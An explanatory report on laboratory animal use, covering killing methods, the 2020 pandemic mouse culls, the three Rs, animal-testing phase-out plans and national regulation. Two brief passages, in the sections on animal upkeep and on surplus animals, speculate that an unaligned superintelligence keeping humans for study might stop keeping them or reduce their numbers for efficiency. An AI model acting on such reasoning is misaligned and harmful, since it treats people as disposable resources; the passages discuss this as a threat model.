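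EU countries may allow rehoming if the animal is healthy enough, poses no danger to people, other animals or the environment, and will be well looked after. Laboratories that rehome animals must have a programme to get them used to life outside the laboratory. In the United States, Minnesota passed a law in 2014 requiring publicly funded research institutions to offer healthy dogs and cats to rescue groups, and other states have since passed similar laws.

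The British and European annual statistics count uses and don't record what happens to the animals afterwards, so they give no rehoming rate. The rate must be very low. Dogs are among the easiest laboratory animals to place in homes, but even if every dog first used in the EU and Norway in 2022 had found one, the rehomed dogs would have been only about 0.1% of the animals used. Some retired chimpanzees have gone to sanctuaries.

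### How do the rules judge methods of killing?

The main American guidelines come from the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), which first convened a panel on the subject in 1963. AVMA's *Humane endings* describes the guidelines as in their ninth edition, published as AVMA (2020). They class methods as acceptable, acceptable with conditions, or unacceptable. A method may be acceptable only with conditions because, for example, it depends on the operator's skill or needs a second step to make sure the animal is dead.

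The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Agents and Methods of Euthanasia by Species* lists injected barbiturates, which cause unconsciousness and then death, as acceptable for rodents. It lists carbon dioxide, breaking the neck and decapitation as acceptable with conditions. Under international guidelines, according to Turner and colleagues, a good method should cause minimal distress and also be easy, inexpensive, safe for staff and tolerable to watch.

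*Annex IV Methods of Killing Animals*, part of the EU directive, lists the methods allowed for each group of animals, with conditions for many of them. Staff may use an overdose of anaesthetic on any group, but carbon dioxide only on rodents. They must then confirm that the animal is dead, for example by checking that its circulation has stopped permanently. National authorities can approve other methods in some cases. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* amended the rules on killing.

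### The carbon dioxide dispute

Exposure to carbon dioxide is the most common method of killing laboratory mice and rats. Air contains about 0.04% carbon dioxide. Turner and colleagues report that mice show fear and laboured breathing at roughly 5 to 15%, and lose consciousness at about 15 to 20%. Researchers think the gas becomes painful above about 47% because it forms acid on the moist lining of the nose and airways.

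European rules require staff to raise the carbon dioxide concentration gradually, so that the animal passes out before the gas hurts. But a slower rise also gives the animal longer to feel short of breath before it passes out. The Canadian authorities recommend replacing 20 to 30% of the chamber's volume each minute, while the American Veterinary Medical Association recommends 30 to 70%, according to *Isoflurane and Carbon Dioxide Elicit Similar Behavioral Responses in Rats*.

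The best evidence that carbon dioxide distresses rodents comes from experiments in which they can leave. Researchers let the gas build up in a chamber that contains food, or whose only exit leads to a brightly lit space that rodents normally avoid. Mice and rats still leave when the concentration reaches 12 to 18%, according to *Humanely Ending the Life of Animals*. Those that cannot get out may rear, jump, freeze or push at the lid. *A Good Death?*, the report of an expert meeting, states that every study of how rodents respond to the gas has found it aversive.

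Turner and colleagues were more cautious. They searched 3,772 papers, found 37 relevant studies, and judged the evidence too poor to settle how much the gas harms rodents' welfare. Many studies had an unclear or high risk of bias. Animals killed with the gas are exposed to it only once, but some studies exposed the same animals repeatedly, in one case more than 50 times over four months, so those animals may have learned to dislike it.

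Even so, Turner and colleagues thought it likely that repeated exposure to carbon dioxide is aversive, and found the reaction hard to distinguish from that to other anaesthetic gases. If those gases are as unpleasant, switching to one of them may help the animals little, but that does not make carbon dioxide humane. The escape experiments suggest that many rodents are probably distressed before they lose consciousness, but it is less certain how badly, or whether another method would be kinder.

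Regulators disagree about the alternatives to carbon dioxide. The EU permits nitrogen and argon for rodents, but Britain does not, because it considers argon aversive and the evidence on nitrogen insufficient. The AVMA accepts neither unless the animal is already anaesthetised. One comparison in mice, *Nitrogen gas produces less behavioural and neurophysiological excitation than carbon dioxide*, gives nitrogen some support. Breaking the neck can be quick, but it requires handling every animal and depends on the operator. *Inconsistency in cervical dislocation*, a survey of British laboratories, found that techniques vary.

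Carbon dioxide remains in use largely for reasons that do not benefit the mice. It is cheap, easy to obtain and suitable for killing several animals at once. It also leaves no drug in the body, so zoos can feed the dead mice to other animals.

### The culls of spring 2020

On 13 March 2020, Harvard Medical School told its laboratories to stop nearly all work unrelated to COVID-19. The neuroscientist Sandeep Datta's laboratory killed 80% of its mice so that staff would not risk infection by coming in to care for them, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Drexel University in Philadelphia gave researchers until 18 March to "cull all non-critical animals" (*Research Involving Animal Models*, 2020).

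Nobody published a national total. The AAMC wrote of thousands of mice, and the campaign group PETA (2020) collected researchers' accounts in a complaint to the US government. Mic's *What happens to research animals as coronavirus closes laboratories?* reported another case from Oregon.

| Laboratory or researcher at | Mice killed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 600 | PETA |
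| Tufts University | more than 500 | PETA |
| University of Pennsylvania | 200, over three-quarters of the colony | PETA |
| Duke University | 168 in one week | PETA |
| Columbia University | 40% of the colony in one day | PETA |
| Harvard Medical School | 80% of the stock | AAMC |
| Oregon Health & Science University | two-thirds of the colony | Mic |

The four counts add up to almost 1,500 mice, which is small compared with the usual number of deaths. If American laboratories use 20 million rats and mice a year, a low estimate, they use nearly 400,000 a week. Many of the mice that died in March 2020 would have died within months anyway, but the closures made researchers kill them before finishing their studies.

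Several researchers were distressed. Isabella Rauch, who ran the Oregon laboratory, described looking at her mice one by one and deciding which would live. Karen Bales of the University of California, Davis, regretted that animals were dying "without having gotten to get the experimental data from them". In New York, Simon Peron's group killed trained mice that were only two weeks from finishing their experiments.

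### Which animals did they keep?

In choosing which animals to keep, universities mostly considered how hard they would be to replace. The University of Virginia (2020) planned to start killing mice if a quarter or less of its animal care staff could work, though it considered this very unlikely. It would keep irreplaceable strains and kill mice from strains that it could buy again or had already frozen.

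The University of Georgia's *Researcher Pandemic Service Reduction Plan* (2020) called for laboratories to cull animals they did not need and label their most valuable cages "VIP" as soon as the university halted research. If staffing fell below 25%, they were to kill mice and rats in unlabelled cages. If it fell below 10%, or the food ran out, they were to kill all the remaining animals. The plan does not show how much of this the university carried out, although PETA (2023) later said that records showed it had killed mice from two studies.

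In *DAR 2020-01*, Huerkamp (2020), who ran the animal facilities at Emory University in Atlanta, gave each laboratory enough "SAVE" stickers for a quarter of its usual number of cages. He stressed that the facilities could still care for every animal. His main worry was food, because supplies might last only three to five weeks if deliveries stopped. Two days later, Emory University's *DAR 2020-03* (2020) still ordered no cull, but encouraged laboratories to keep as few animals as they could, "as billing will still occur".

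The University of Georgia's *URAR ACU Disaster Plan* sets the order in which staff rescue animals from a fire or flood. They first save those that researchers have marked as irreplaceable or necessary for critical research. They then rescue the rest by species, starting with primates, then dogs, cats, ferrets and horses, and ending with amphibians, reptiles and fish. A marked mouse from a unique line would thus be rescued before an unmarked monkey.

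Long studies gave some animals better protection. Harvard let one person at a time continue visiting Datta's laboratory to follow mice that researchers had studied from birth for over two years, because stopping would have made the earlier data almost useless. A researcher at the University of Chicago saved his youngest and pregnant mice so he could rebuild the colony quickly.

PETA asked why the government had paid for animals that universities could so easily call non-essential. The word is weaker evidence than PETA suggests, because an experiment can be worth doing but not worth the risk of infecting staff. Some institutions found alternatives to culling. According to DW's *Lab animals in the coronavirus crisis*, the animal welfare officer of Germany's Max Planck Society was already securing three months of supplies at the end of February. *Three Pillars of Automated Home-Cage Phenotyping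 of Mice* cites a survey by Tecniplast, a laboratory cage manufacturer, in which almost half of 12 facilities organised staff in shifts instead of culling. That sample is too small to show what was typical.

Laboratories also rushed to preserve strains. In *Saving science by saving mice* (2020), the Jackson Laboratory offered to freeze embryos and sperm for laboratories that were closing, adding to its collection of more than 11,500 strains.

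### What ends an animal's upkeep

Laboratories usually pay to keep an animal for as long as its study lasts, but they may stop sooner if their resources fall. Researchers were presumably as curious about their mice in late March 2020 as they had been in February, but looking after the animals now carried a risk to people's health.

Musk's argument depends on a superintelligence needing almost no resources to keep humans. Even if that were true at first, the AI might later find another use for the land or energy that people need, or finish the study it was keeping them for. Its curiosity about people might then no longer outweigh the value of using those resources elsewhere, even if it had a year earlier.

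## What do the three Rs ask for, and what have they achieved?

The three Rs are replacement, reduction and refinement: use no animals where possible, otherwise use fewer, and cause them less suffering. Two British scientists, Russell and Burch (1959), proposed them in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*. The book grew out of a project that the Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, a British charity, began in 1954. According to *Replacement, reduction and refinement* (2002), the book went out of print and scientists at first gave its ideas little attention. Research funders and lawmakers in many countries have since adopted the three Rs. Hubrecht and Carter (2019), in *The 3Rs and Humane Experimental Technique*, trace the three Rs to a scientific and non-confrontational approach.

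### What Russell and Burch meant

Russell and Burch wanted to remove what they called inhumanity, meaning distress in the animal, such as pain, fear or hunger. They insisted that the word was not a criticism of the scientist. Some distress is direct, meaning that the experiment would cause it even if done perfectly. For example, a test of a painkiller may need some animals to stay in pain. Other distress is contingent, meaning that it comes from things the experiment does not need, such as rough handling.

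The table shows Russell and Burch's definitions, as quoted in Tannenbaum and Bennett's *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now* (2015), alongside the current ones in NC3Rs' *The 3Rs*.

| | Russell and Burch | NC3Rs, basic version | NC3Rs, updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | "the substitution for conscious living higher animals of insentient material" | Avoiding or replacing animals where researchers would otherwise have used them | Speeding up the development and use of models and tools that can answer important questions without animals |
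| Reduction | Using fewer animals to obtain "information of a given amount and precision" | Using as few animals as the scientific aims allow | Designing and analysing animal experiments so that the results are robust and reproducible |
| Refinement | "any decrease in the incidence or severity of inhumane procedures" on the animals still used | Minimising pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm | Improving welfare with the latest techniques, and learning how welfare affects results |

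Russell and Burch defined replacement as the use of material that cannot feel, which could still include animals. They counted surgery on a fully anaesthetised animal that never wakes as "relative" replacement, because the animal feels nothing. Only "absolute" replacement needs no animals at any stage. Tannenbaum and Bennett point out that most later writers define replacement as not using animals and wrongly credit that definition to Russell and Burch's 1959 book.

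NC3Rs similarly distinguishes full from partial replacement. Partial replacement includes work on fruit flies, roundworms and very young embryos, and on cells from animals killed only for their tissue. A laboratory can therefore count an experiment as partial replacement while still breeding and killing mice for it.

Russell and Burch asked scientists to treat animals humanely, not to give up any line of research. They wanted to promote humane treatment "without prejudice to scientific and medical aims", which Tannenbaum and Bennett read to mean that scientists need not compromise those aims to reduce an animal's distress. Applying all three Rs to a pointless experiment reduces the number of animals used and the pain they suffer, but does not rule the experiment out. British and EU law separately require a harm-benefit analysis to judge whether an experiment is worth doing.

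### How many animals does an experiment need?

Suppose a researcher gives a drug to one group of mice and a dummy treatment to another group of the same size, then compares the averages. The number of mice needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(z(α/2) + z(β))² / d²

Here d is the difference the researcher wants to detect, measured in standard deviations. The two z values come from the bell curve and depend on how much risk of error the researcher accepts. α is the chance of finding an effect when there is none, usually 5%, which gives z(α/2) = 1.96. β is the chance of missing a real effect. Researchers commonly accept a β of 20%, called 80% power, which gives z(β) = 0.84.

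The formula follows from how much averages vary by chance. With n mice in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The researcher claims an effect only if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference, d, has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

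If d = 1, the formula gives 15.7, or 16 mice per group after rounding up. If d = 0.5, it gives 63. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many animals. (The exact numbers are one higher in each case, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same mice.)

Researchers can't usually make a drug work better, but they can make the mice or the measurements less variable. Halving the standard deviation doubles the effect size d and cuts the number of mice needed to a quarter. This was a large part of Russell and Burch's case for reduction. They wrote that removing an unwanted source of variation brings "greater precision, and hence fewer experimental animals". But a result from one strain in one kind of cage may not hold elsewhere.

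Using too few animals also wastes lives. An experiment with five mice in each of two groups has about a 35% chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation. Roughly two out of three such experiments would therefore use ten mice and miss a real effect.

The experiments that did detect the true effect would overstate it by at least 24%, because with groups of five only an observed difference of more than 1.24 standard deviations passes the threshold. A second laboratory that took 1.24 as the real difference would plan for 11 mice per group when it needed 16, and might well fail to repeat the finding. Small experiments were one reason so many drugs seemed to help mice with motor neurone disease and then failed in larger tests.

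NC3Rs' updated definition of reduction doesn't mention using fewer animals, partly because a researcher may have to use more mice in one experiment so that nobody has to repeat it. But the looser wording makes reduction harder to check, because a laboratory could meet the definition while using more animals every year.

Researchers can also learn more from each animal. A laboratory that follows a growing tumour for five weeks by killing ten mice each week needs 50 mice. If it can scan the same ten mice every week, it needs only those ten, but each may be anaesthetised five times. Russell and Burch thought of the total harm as the distress of each animal multiplied by the number of animals. Tannenbaum and Bennett note that Russell and Burch never said whether it is better to hurt a few animals badly or many slightly, and that this is an ethical choice that science can't settle.

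### Has refinement worked?

Refinement covers most of the improvements described in earlier sections, such as pain relief, humane endpoints, nesting material and lifting mice in a tunnel. It is the hardest of the three Rs to measure. The best available figure is the number of animal uses that European researchers grade as severe. According to the European Commission, that number fell from 976,445 in 2018 to 703,461 in 2023, or from 10.9% of uses to 8.7%.

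Gentler methods explain only part of that fall. In France the share of uses graded severe fell from 14% in 2021 to 9.3% in 2023, which the French authorities attribute partly to changes in what they count and partly to better training in grading. Finland's severe uses fell by more than half between 2020 and 2023, and its authorities think the main cause was a drop in experiments on the nervous system. The statistics also don't reflect gentler handling and better housing, because these don't change an animal's grade.

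### What can replace an animal?

The simplest replacement is a cell culture. A technician grows human cells in a dish, adds a chemical and measures how many die. This is quick and cheap, but a flat layer of one cell type behaves only roughly like an organ.

Organoids are clusters of cells that organise themselves into something like a tiny liver or gut. An organ chip is a small plastic device in which several types of human cell grow along narrow channels while fluid flows past them, as blood would. Some chips also stretch the cells to imitate breathing or a heartbeat. FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* cites a study in which a liver chip identified 87% of the drugs known to have injured patients' livers. (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines in the United States.)

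A chip for one organ can't show everything a drug does. The liver, for example, may turn a harmless drug into a substance that damages the heart. Researchers are trying to capture such effects by connecting chips for different organs.

Computer models are another option. One common type uses known figures for blood flow and organ size to calculate how quickly the body absorbs a drug, where the drug goes, and how the body breaks it down and gets rid of it. Others are trained on data from past drugs to predict which new ones will be toxic. All of these models depend on earlier measurements, many of them from animals.

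The strongest example in favour of testing on human cells is TGN1412, an antibody drug that researchers had given to monkeys at up to 500 times the planned human dose without seeing harm. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London took it, and within minutes all six had a violent immune reaction that led to organ failure. The drug's target works differently in monkeys and people. Scientists then developed tests that expose human blood or immune cells to a new antibody to check for the same reaction. But according to the title of a 2015 paper that the FDA cites on the case, the whole-blood version of the test predicts the TGN1412 reaction poorly. Human cells can reveal dangers that tests on monkeys miss, but whether they do depends on which cells researchers use and how they test them.

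### Plans to phase out animal tests

In a roadmap published on 10 April 2025, the FDA said it aimed to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. It began with monoclonal antibodies, drugs made of identical copies of one antibody. Animal tests are especially poor at predicting how people will respond to these drugs, because animals' immune systems often attack human antibodies. Developing a typical antibody drug uses 144 monkeys, at up to $50,000 each.

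That price comes from a calculator on the website of Emulate, which sells organ chips. Even at that price, the monkeys would cost about $7 million, or 1% of the $650–750 million that the FDA says it costs to develop such a drug. Saving on monkeys is therefore a fairly weak incentive for a drug company, though saving months of testing may be a stronger one.

When the FDA announced the plan, its commissioner, Martin Makary, said that it could eventually spare thousands of animals a year. A year later, in *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), the agency rated all eight of its first-year goals as achieved or exceeded. In December 2025 it had issued draft guidance that shortens or drops the six-month monkey study for antibodies. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance on how to show that a non-animal method is good enough. A company has to define what the method is for, explain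 its relevance to human biology, and show that it is technically reliable and can support the decision at hand.

Some of the agency's ratings are generous. It marked a public database of toxicity results as achieved, although it has only laid the foundation for one. It counts its first approved AI tool as a success, but that tool analyzes liver images in human trials and doesn't replace an animal test. The agency expects the antibody guidance to save hundreds of monkeys a year, but even 1,000 would be less than 1% of the primates that American facilities reported in 2025.

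People in the industry welcomed the FDA's direction but doubted the speed of change, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA celebrates progress to end animal testing but experts warn there's still* (2026). The drug company Vanda complained that the March guidance contains no clear example of an accepted method that fully replaces an animal test. An executive at Charles River, which runs animal studies for drug companies, called the change "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (2026) covers a paper in which experts saw early results but named scaling up and agreement between countries as the next problems. Agreement matters because a company that sells a drug worldwide has to satisfy every regulator, including those that still want the animal data. The American anti-vivisection society NAVS, in its *Crossroads2029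 Progress Report FDA 2026 Q2* (2026), lists similar guidance that encourages companies to skip animal studies when existing data already show how safe a product is.

The FDA often says that more than 90% of drugs that pass animal tests never win approval. Matthew Bailey of the National Association for Biomedical Research replied that only 9.6% of drugs tested in people win approval, so animal studies do about as well as human trials. These are practically the same statistic, because drugs normally reach human trials only after passing animal tests. Neither figure shows how many of the failures better tests, animal or non-animal, would have caught. Bailey's request for the success rate of drugs developed with non-animal methods alone is fair, but too few such drugs exist to calculate it.

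In April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would give priority to human-focused research, and in July it said it would no longer invite applications for work that uses only animal models (NIH, 2025). The announcement confused neuroscientists, according to The Transmitter's *NIH proposal sows concerns over future of animal research, unnecessary costs*. The NIH explained that it would still fund animal studies that are scientifically justified. The Animal Welfare Institute's *NIH Announces Major Change in Funding Priorities* (2025) calls the change an important symbolic shift, which seems about right, since researchers can still get funding for projects that use only animals.

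The British government published its strategy, *Replacing animals in science*, in November 2025. The first deadlines were easy to meet. The government wanted laboratories to stop using rabbits for the standard test for fever-causing contaminants by the end of 2025, and to use only approved alternatives for British tests of skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy by the end of 2026. In 2025 the Home Office recorded no procedures for the rabbit fever test, skin irritation or eye irritation. It recorded 31 for skin allergy, on mice, under rules that Britain shares with the EU.

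The later priorities are more ambitious. They include acute poisoning tests on fish, and studies in dogs and monkeys of how drugs move through the body and affect the heart. In 2025 British procedures on dogs rose by 9% and those on primates by 15%, and most procedures on both were for regulatory testing. Progress on these tests will be a much better measure of the strategy than whether it meets its first deadlines.

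The European Commission promised in 2023 to draw up a roadmap for ending animal tests of chemical safety. But the number of animal uses to comply with the EU's industrial chemicals law rose by 41% between 2018 and 2023, to 174,634. The Commission thinks this may be because regulators rechecked safety files that companies had submitted years earlier, found information missing, and asked for new tests. The rules also often require safety evidence to come from animals.

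### Antibodies grown in mice

An alternative to using animals may exist for decades without everyone adopting it. Hospitals and laboratories use monoclonal antibodies in diagnostic tests and drugs. These antibodies come from hybridomas, cells that scientists make by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell. Manufacturers can grow hybridomas in flasks or tanks. In the older ascites method, staff inject the cells into a mouse's belly, where they form tumours and fill the abdomen with antibody-rich fluid. Staff then draw off the fluid with a needle.

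European laboratories used mice this way 35,981 times in 2023, 98.5% of them in France, and graded 95.1% of the uses as severe.

The French authorities gave the European Commission several reasons for repeatedly renewing the licences for limited periods. Hospitals rely on the antibodies for diagnosis, and an interruption in supply could harm patients. All the manufacturers have begun working on alternatives, but some have had trouble making enough antibody of the right quality. A manufacturer that changes how it makes an antibody may also have to prove again that the diagnostic test works, and wait for approval in each country that buys the test. The authorities also worry that a sudden ban would send the work to countries that protect animals less.

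These are real obstacles, but laboratories in other countries overcame them, and French use fell by 28% in 2023 alone, from 49,038 to 35,424. France may also look worse than its neighbours partly because its manufacturers sell antibodies abroad, so a hospital in a country that reports no ascites mice may still rely on French mice. The manufacturer pays for the change and the mice get most of the benefit, which probably explains much of the delay.

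The rabbit fever test has lasted for similar reasons. Laboratories inject a sample of a product into rabbits and check whether their temperature rises. European uses fell by 40% between 2018 and 2023, but there were still 17,770 in 2023. French manufacturers export vaccines to countries that still require the test, and the European decision to drop it for medicines does not cover medical devices. In Ireland, uses nearly doubled in 2023 because laboratories were using rabbits to validate the test's replacement.

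Sometimes nobody has a good replacement for the animals and demand grows. French manufacturers used rabbits 170,363 times in 2023 to make one transplant-rejection drug, which hospitals around the world want because it works. That is close to half of all rabbit uses reported in the EU and Norway.

### Are the numbers falling because of the three Rs?

British laboratories carried out fewer procedures in 2025 than in any other year under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. In the EU and Norway, the number of animals used for the first time fell by 9.6% between 2018 and 2023, and uses for regulatory testing fell by 35.1%. The Commission left British figures out of both years, so Brexit does not explain the European falls.

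It is harder to say how much of this the three Rs caused. The Home Office's list of things that determine the British total includes the focus of research, the state of the economy and new technologies, but not the three Rs. The number of procedures in Britain fell from 1987 to 2001, rose until 2015 and has mostly fallen since. British law required researchers to consider alternatives throughout that time, so the duty alone can't explain these changes. Much of the rise came from a new scientific fashion for genetically altered mice, which laboratories began breeding in large numbers.

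The best evidence that replacement works comes from tests on batches of medicines and vaccines. In the EU and Norway, uses of animals for batch potency testing fell by 298,209 between 2018 and 2023, more than half of the total fall in regulatory uses. The Commission says regulators and companies adopted alternatives in this area over the period. In Britain, Botox tests on mice nearly disappeared, which accounts for roughly half of the fall in total procedures from 2024 to 2025. Companies test every batch for the same narrow property, so a cell-based test only has to measure that property.

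Even in regulatory testing, new methods explain only part of the decline. Skin irritation tests, which have well-established alternatives, fell by 29.6%, but month-long toxicity studies, which have no accepted full replacement, fell by 32.3%. Something else must have reduced the toxicity studies, perhaps fewer products in development, better use of existing data, or work moving abroad. The French authorities think the 21% drop in the number of primates used for the first time in France in 2023 may reflect lower demand after the pandemic, but could also reflect supply problems or the transfer of studies to countries with weaker rules.

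Uses of animals in basic research fell by 30.3% between 2018 and 2023, but about 60% of that drop came from one category, research on animal behaviour and biology. Without that category, the fall is about 16%. Over the same period, uses for animal welfare research rose by about 405,000, and uses for the preservation of species, mostly of fish, rose by about 486,000. Countries may have moved some similar studies from one category to another, so the 30.3% figure could overstate the real fall.

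The mix of species changed as well. From 2018 to 2023 the number of mice used for the first time fell by 19.3%, rats by 30.5% and dogs by 43.6%, while the number of fish rose by 11.9% and zebrafish by 34.6%. The total, with every animal counted equally, fell by less than 10% in those five years, but someone who thinks a fish suffers much less than a mouse can see the change as greater progress.

Governments sometimes claim too much for their own programmes. France opened a national centre for the three Rs in 2021, and its authorities say that the 18% fall in animal uses in 2023 can be linked to the centre's work. By then the centre had funded 35 research projects, some of which had barely started. They probably could not have prevented about 340,000 uses in one year.

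Opponents of animal research argue that the three Rs help keep it going. NC3Rs reports that the British public supports animal research on condition that researchers apply the three Rs. A laboratory that can say it applies them may therefore face less pressure to stop. European laboratories still use about eight million animals a year, 67 years after Russell and Burch's book.

Defenders can reply that Russell and Burch never promised an end to animal research. They expected replacement to be gradual and thought it unlikely ever to "absorb the whole of experimental biology". They warned against relying on it alone, because animals in laboratories today gain nothing from a method that arrives in 20 years, but do gain from pain relief. Defenders also argue that the totals might have been far higher without the three Rs, since science has grown so much since 1959. This is plausible but difficult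 to quantify, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Defenders and critics of the three Rs are partly answering different questions. The record supports the defenders on narrow, repetitive tests, where scientists can define exactly what an alternative must do. It supports the critics on open-ended research, where scientists choose their own questions and the three Rs don't govern that choice.

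### What happens to the animals that researchers no longer need?

When a company replaces a mouse test with a cell test, the mice it would have used are never bred. If replacement succeeded completely, there would be almost no laboratory mice, and many inbred strains would survive only as frozen embryos and sperm.

Never being bred is very likely better for a mouse that would have spent its last weeks with tumours growing in its belly. This is less obvious for a healthy animal that would have had company, food and a quick death, because it depends on how good such a life is. Campaigners for replacement generally accept that neither animal will exist, since they want less suffering and are not trying to maintain the number of laboratory mice.

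Replacement and reduction lead to fewer animals being kept, whereas people who expect a superintelligence to keep humans for study want humans to go on existing. A keeper could favour replacement and reduction without any sympathy for its subjects. Russell and Burch called reduction the most "obviously, immediately, and universally advantageous in terms of efficiency", and an unaligned superintelligence could favour it for that reason alone.

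## What does the law forbid, and who enforces it?

The three Rs guide scientists who have already decided to do an experiment. British and EU law also lets public officials refuse the experiment and bans some kinds of suffering, however useful the results might be. American law mostly leaves the decision to a committee that the researcher's own institution appoints, and its main statute does not cover most laboratory mice.

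Suppose a university neuroscientist wants to test a drug on 80 SOD1-G93A mice, which are genetically altered to develop motor neurone disease, and to kill each mouse once it can no longer turn itself upright.

| Question about the study | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules cover the mice? | Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | National laws based on Directive 2010/63/EU | Conditions attached to federal health funding, if the university takes any |
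| Who can refuse permission? | The Home Office | An authority that each country chooses | A committee that the university appoints |
| Must anyone weigh the suffering against the expected benefit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there an upper limit on suffering? | Yes | Yes, but countries can seek an exception | No |

### Three licences in Britain

The university needs an establishment licence, the study needs a project licence, and anyone who doses the mice needs a personal licence. At the end of 2024 Britain had 134 licensed establishments, 2,315 active project licences and 13,311 personal licences, according to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*.

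The university's ethics body reviews the plan first. A government inspector then has 40 working days to assess it, or 55 if it is complex. The inspector asks whether a method without animals could answer the question, whether the study needs as many as 80 mice, and how to reduce their suffering. The humane endpoint may be the hardest part to settle. Killing the mice at the first clear sign of weakness might lower the grade from severe to moderate, but would show less about whether the drug prolongs life.

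The licence limits the methods, the number of mice and how much they may suffer. If a mouse suffers more than the licence allows, the neuroscientist must tell the regulator. In 2024 the regulator received 2,466 reports of broken or probably broken limits. The government seeks advice from the Animals in Science Committee on severe procedures with dogs, cats, horses or primates, but does not have to for mice.

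The licensing team had the equivalent of 8.2 full-time inspectors at the end of 2024. That year the regulator granted 472 new project licences and amended 905, or about 58 new licences and 110 amendments per inspector. Licence fees from universities, companies and scientists are supposed to cover the regulator's costs.

### The EU's harm-benefit analysis and upper limit

The EU directive requires governments to pass their own laws, so the neuroscientist would apply to a regional authority in Germany and to the research ministry in France. The directive also requires an impartial evaluation, independent of the people running the study, that weighs the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefits.

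For this study, the harm is the worsening paralysis of up to 80 mice over several weeks. The benefit depends on how much a treatment would help patients and how likely the experiment is to lead to one. Motor neurone disease is fatal, which counts in the study's favour. But few patients have the mutation that these mice carry, and many earlier drugs failed to help the mice. An evaluator who knew this might ask for stronger evidence from cell experiments first.

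No formula weighs a mouse's paralysis against medical progress, so careful evaluators can disagree. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, suggest considering how serious the disease is, how many people have it, and how soon a benefit would arrive. They trace the method to the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who accepted painful medical experiments on dogs only if they had a definite aim and a fair chance of helping people.

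Research driven by curiosity is harder to assess. The directive permits basic research and counts knowledge as a benefit. Azilagbetor and colleagues cite a proposal by Bout and others that basic research with great scientific value but no likely use within about 20 years should cause no more than moderate harm. The proposal is not law, but it shows that people who accept animal research may think curiosity justifies less suffering than medicine does.

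Article 15 of the European Union directive bans a procedure if the pain, suffering or distress is severe, likely to be long-lasting and impossible to relieve. All three conditions have to apply, so an experiment that causes severe suffering for a short time is still legal. The mouse study would probably be allowed, because staff would kill the paralysed mice within weeks and could ease some of their discomfort. A government can provisionally allow a banned procedure for exceptional scientific reasons, and the Commission then decides whether the permission stands.

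The directive calls animal welfare a value of the EU, but its legal basis is the EU's power to run a single market. Countries had protected laboratory animals to different degrees, which lawmakers considered a barrier to trade. Governments may keep stricter rules that they already had in 2010. Each year they must inspect at least a third of the laboratories that use animals, and carry out some inspections without warning.

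### The American committee

The US Animal Welfare Act does not cover the study, because the Act excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. If the university receives money from the National Institutes of Health, it must follow the Public Health Service's policy on laboratory animals, which covers all vertebrates. The university gives the government a written assurance that it will comply, and risks losing grants if it does not. A private company without such grants could run the same study with no federal review, although many companies seek accreditation voluntarily.

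The neuroscientist submits the plan to the university's institutional animal care and use committee. The policy requires the committee to have at least five members, including a vet, a scientist who works with animals, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no connection to the university. According to *Institutional animal care and use committees*, most American research institutions allow a single member to approve a proposal without a meeting of the full committee.

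The committee would ask about pain relief, the number of mice and the humane endpoint, but it would not have to decide whether the drug is worth testing. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of committees in several countries. It found that members discussed harms more often than benefits, and that some had been told not to consider a project's value to society. In the United States, the government's grant reviewers usually assess the science before the committee sees the proposal, so no single body has to weigh the harm to the mice against the knowledge expected from the experiment.

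If the neuroscientist used hamsters instead, the Animal Welfare Act would apply. The Department of Agriculture would inspect the university at least once a year, and the university would have to report and explain any painful procedure done without pain relief. But Congress barred the department from regulating how scientists design or carry out their experiments. If the committee agrees, an American researcher may therefore leave severe pain untreated for as long as the experiment requires.

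### Why the American Act leaves out rats, mice and birds

The exclusion of rats, mice and birds from the Animal Welfare Act began as an administrative decision. In 1970 Congress extended the Act to any other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture determined were used for research, and the Department of Agriculture then left them out of its regulations. Covering them would have required the department to inspect many more laboratories and count millions more animals.

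Campaigners challenged the exclusion in court. A federal judge ruled in their favour in 1992, but an appeals court threw out the case two years later because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient legal stake of their own. The plaintiffs in a later lawsuit included a student who had worked with rats and said their treatment distressed her. In 2000 the department settled that case by agreeing to write rules for the excluded animals.

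Research organisations objected to the cost and paperwork, and Congress blocked the plan. In 2002 it wrote the exclusion into the Act through an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how much a mouse can suffer. The Act has covered hamsters and guinea pigs, which are also rodents, since 1966.

### Countries that leave it to the institution

Taylor and Alvarez estimated that in 2015 China used about 20.5 million animals and Japan about 15 million, both more than their figure for the United States. Japan's general animal welfare law, from 1973, regulates how scientists carry out experiments but leaves review to committees run by the institutions, according to Milford and colleagues. The neuroscientist there would need approval from one of these committees, but not from a government inspector.

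China issued national regulations on laboratory animals in 1988. They deal mainly with the quality and health of the animals and with licences, although one article tells staff not to tease or mistreat them. A 2018 national standard describes how to review the ethics of an experiment, but it is only a recommendation. A Chinese university could review the mouse study as strictly as a British one, but this depends more on the institution than it does in Britain.

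Scientific journals can fill part of the gap by refusing papers on experiments that no committee approved. *Establishing the first institutional animal care and use committee in Egypt* describes a committee that at first met for about an hour to consider one or two proposals. Meetings grew to three to five hours as researchers found they needed the committee's approval to publish abroad. Editors can therefore influence animal care in countries with few rules, but only when researchers want to publish.

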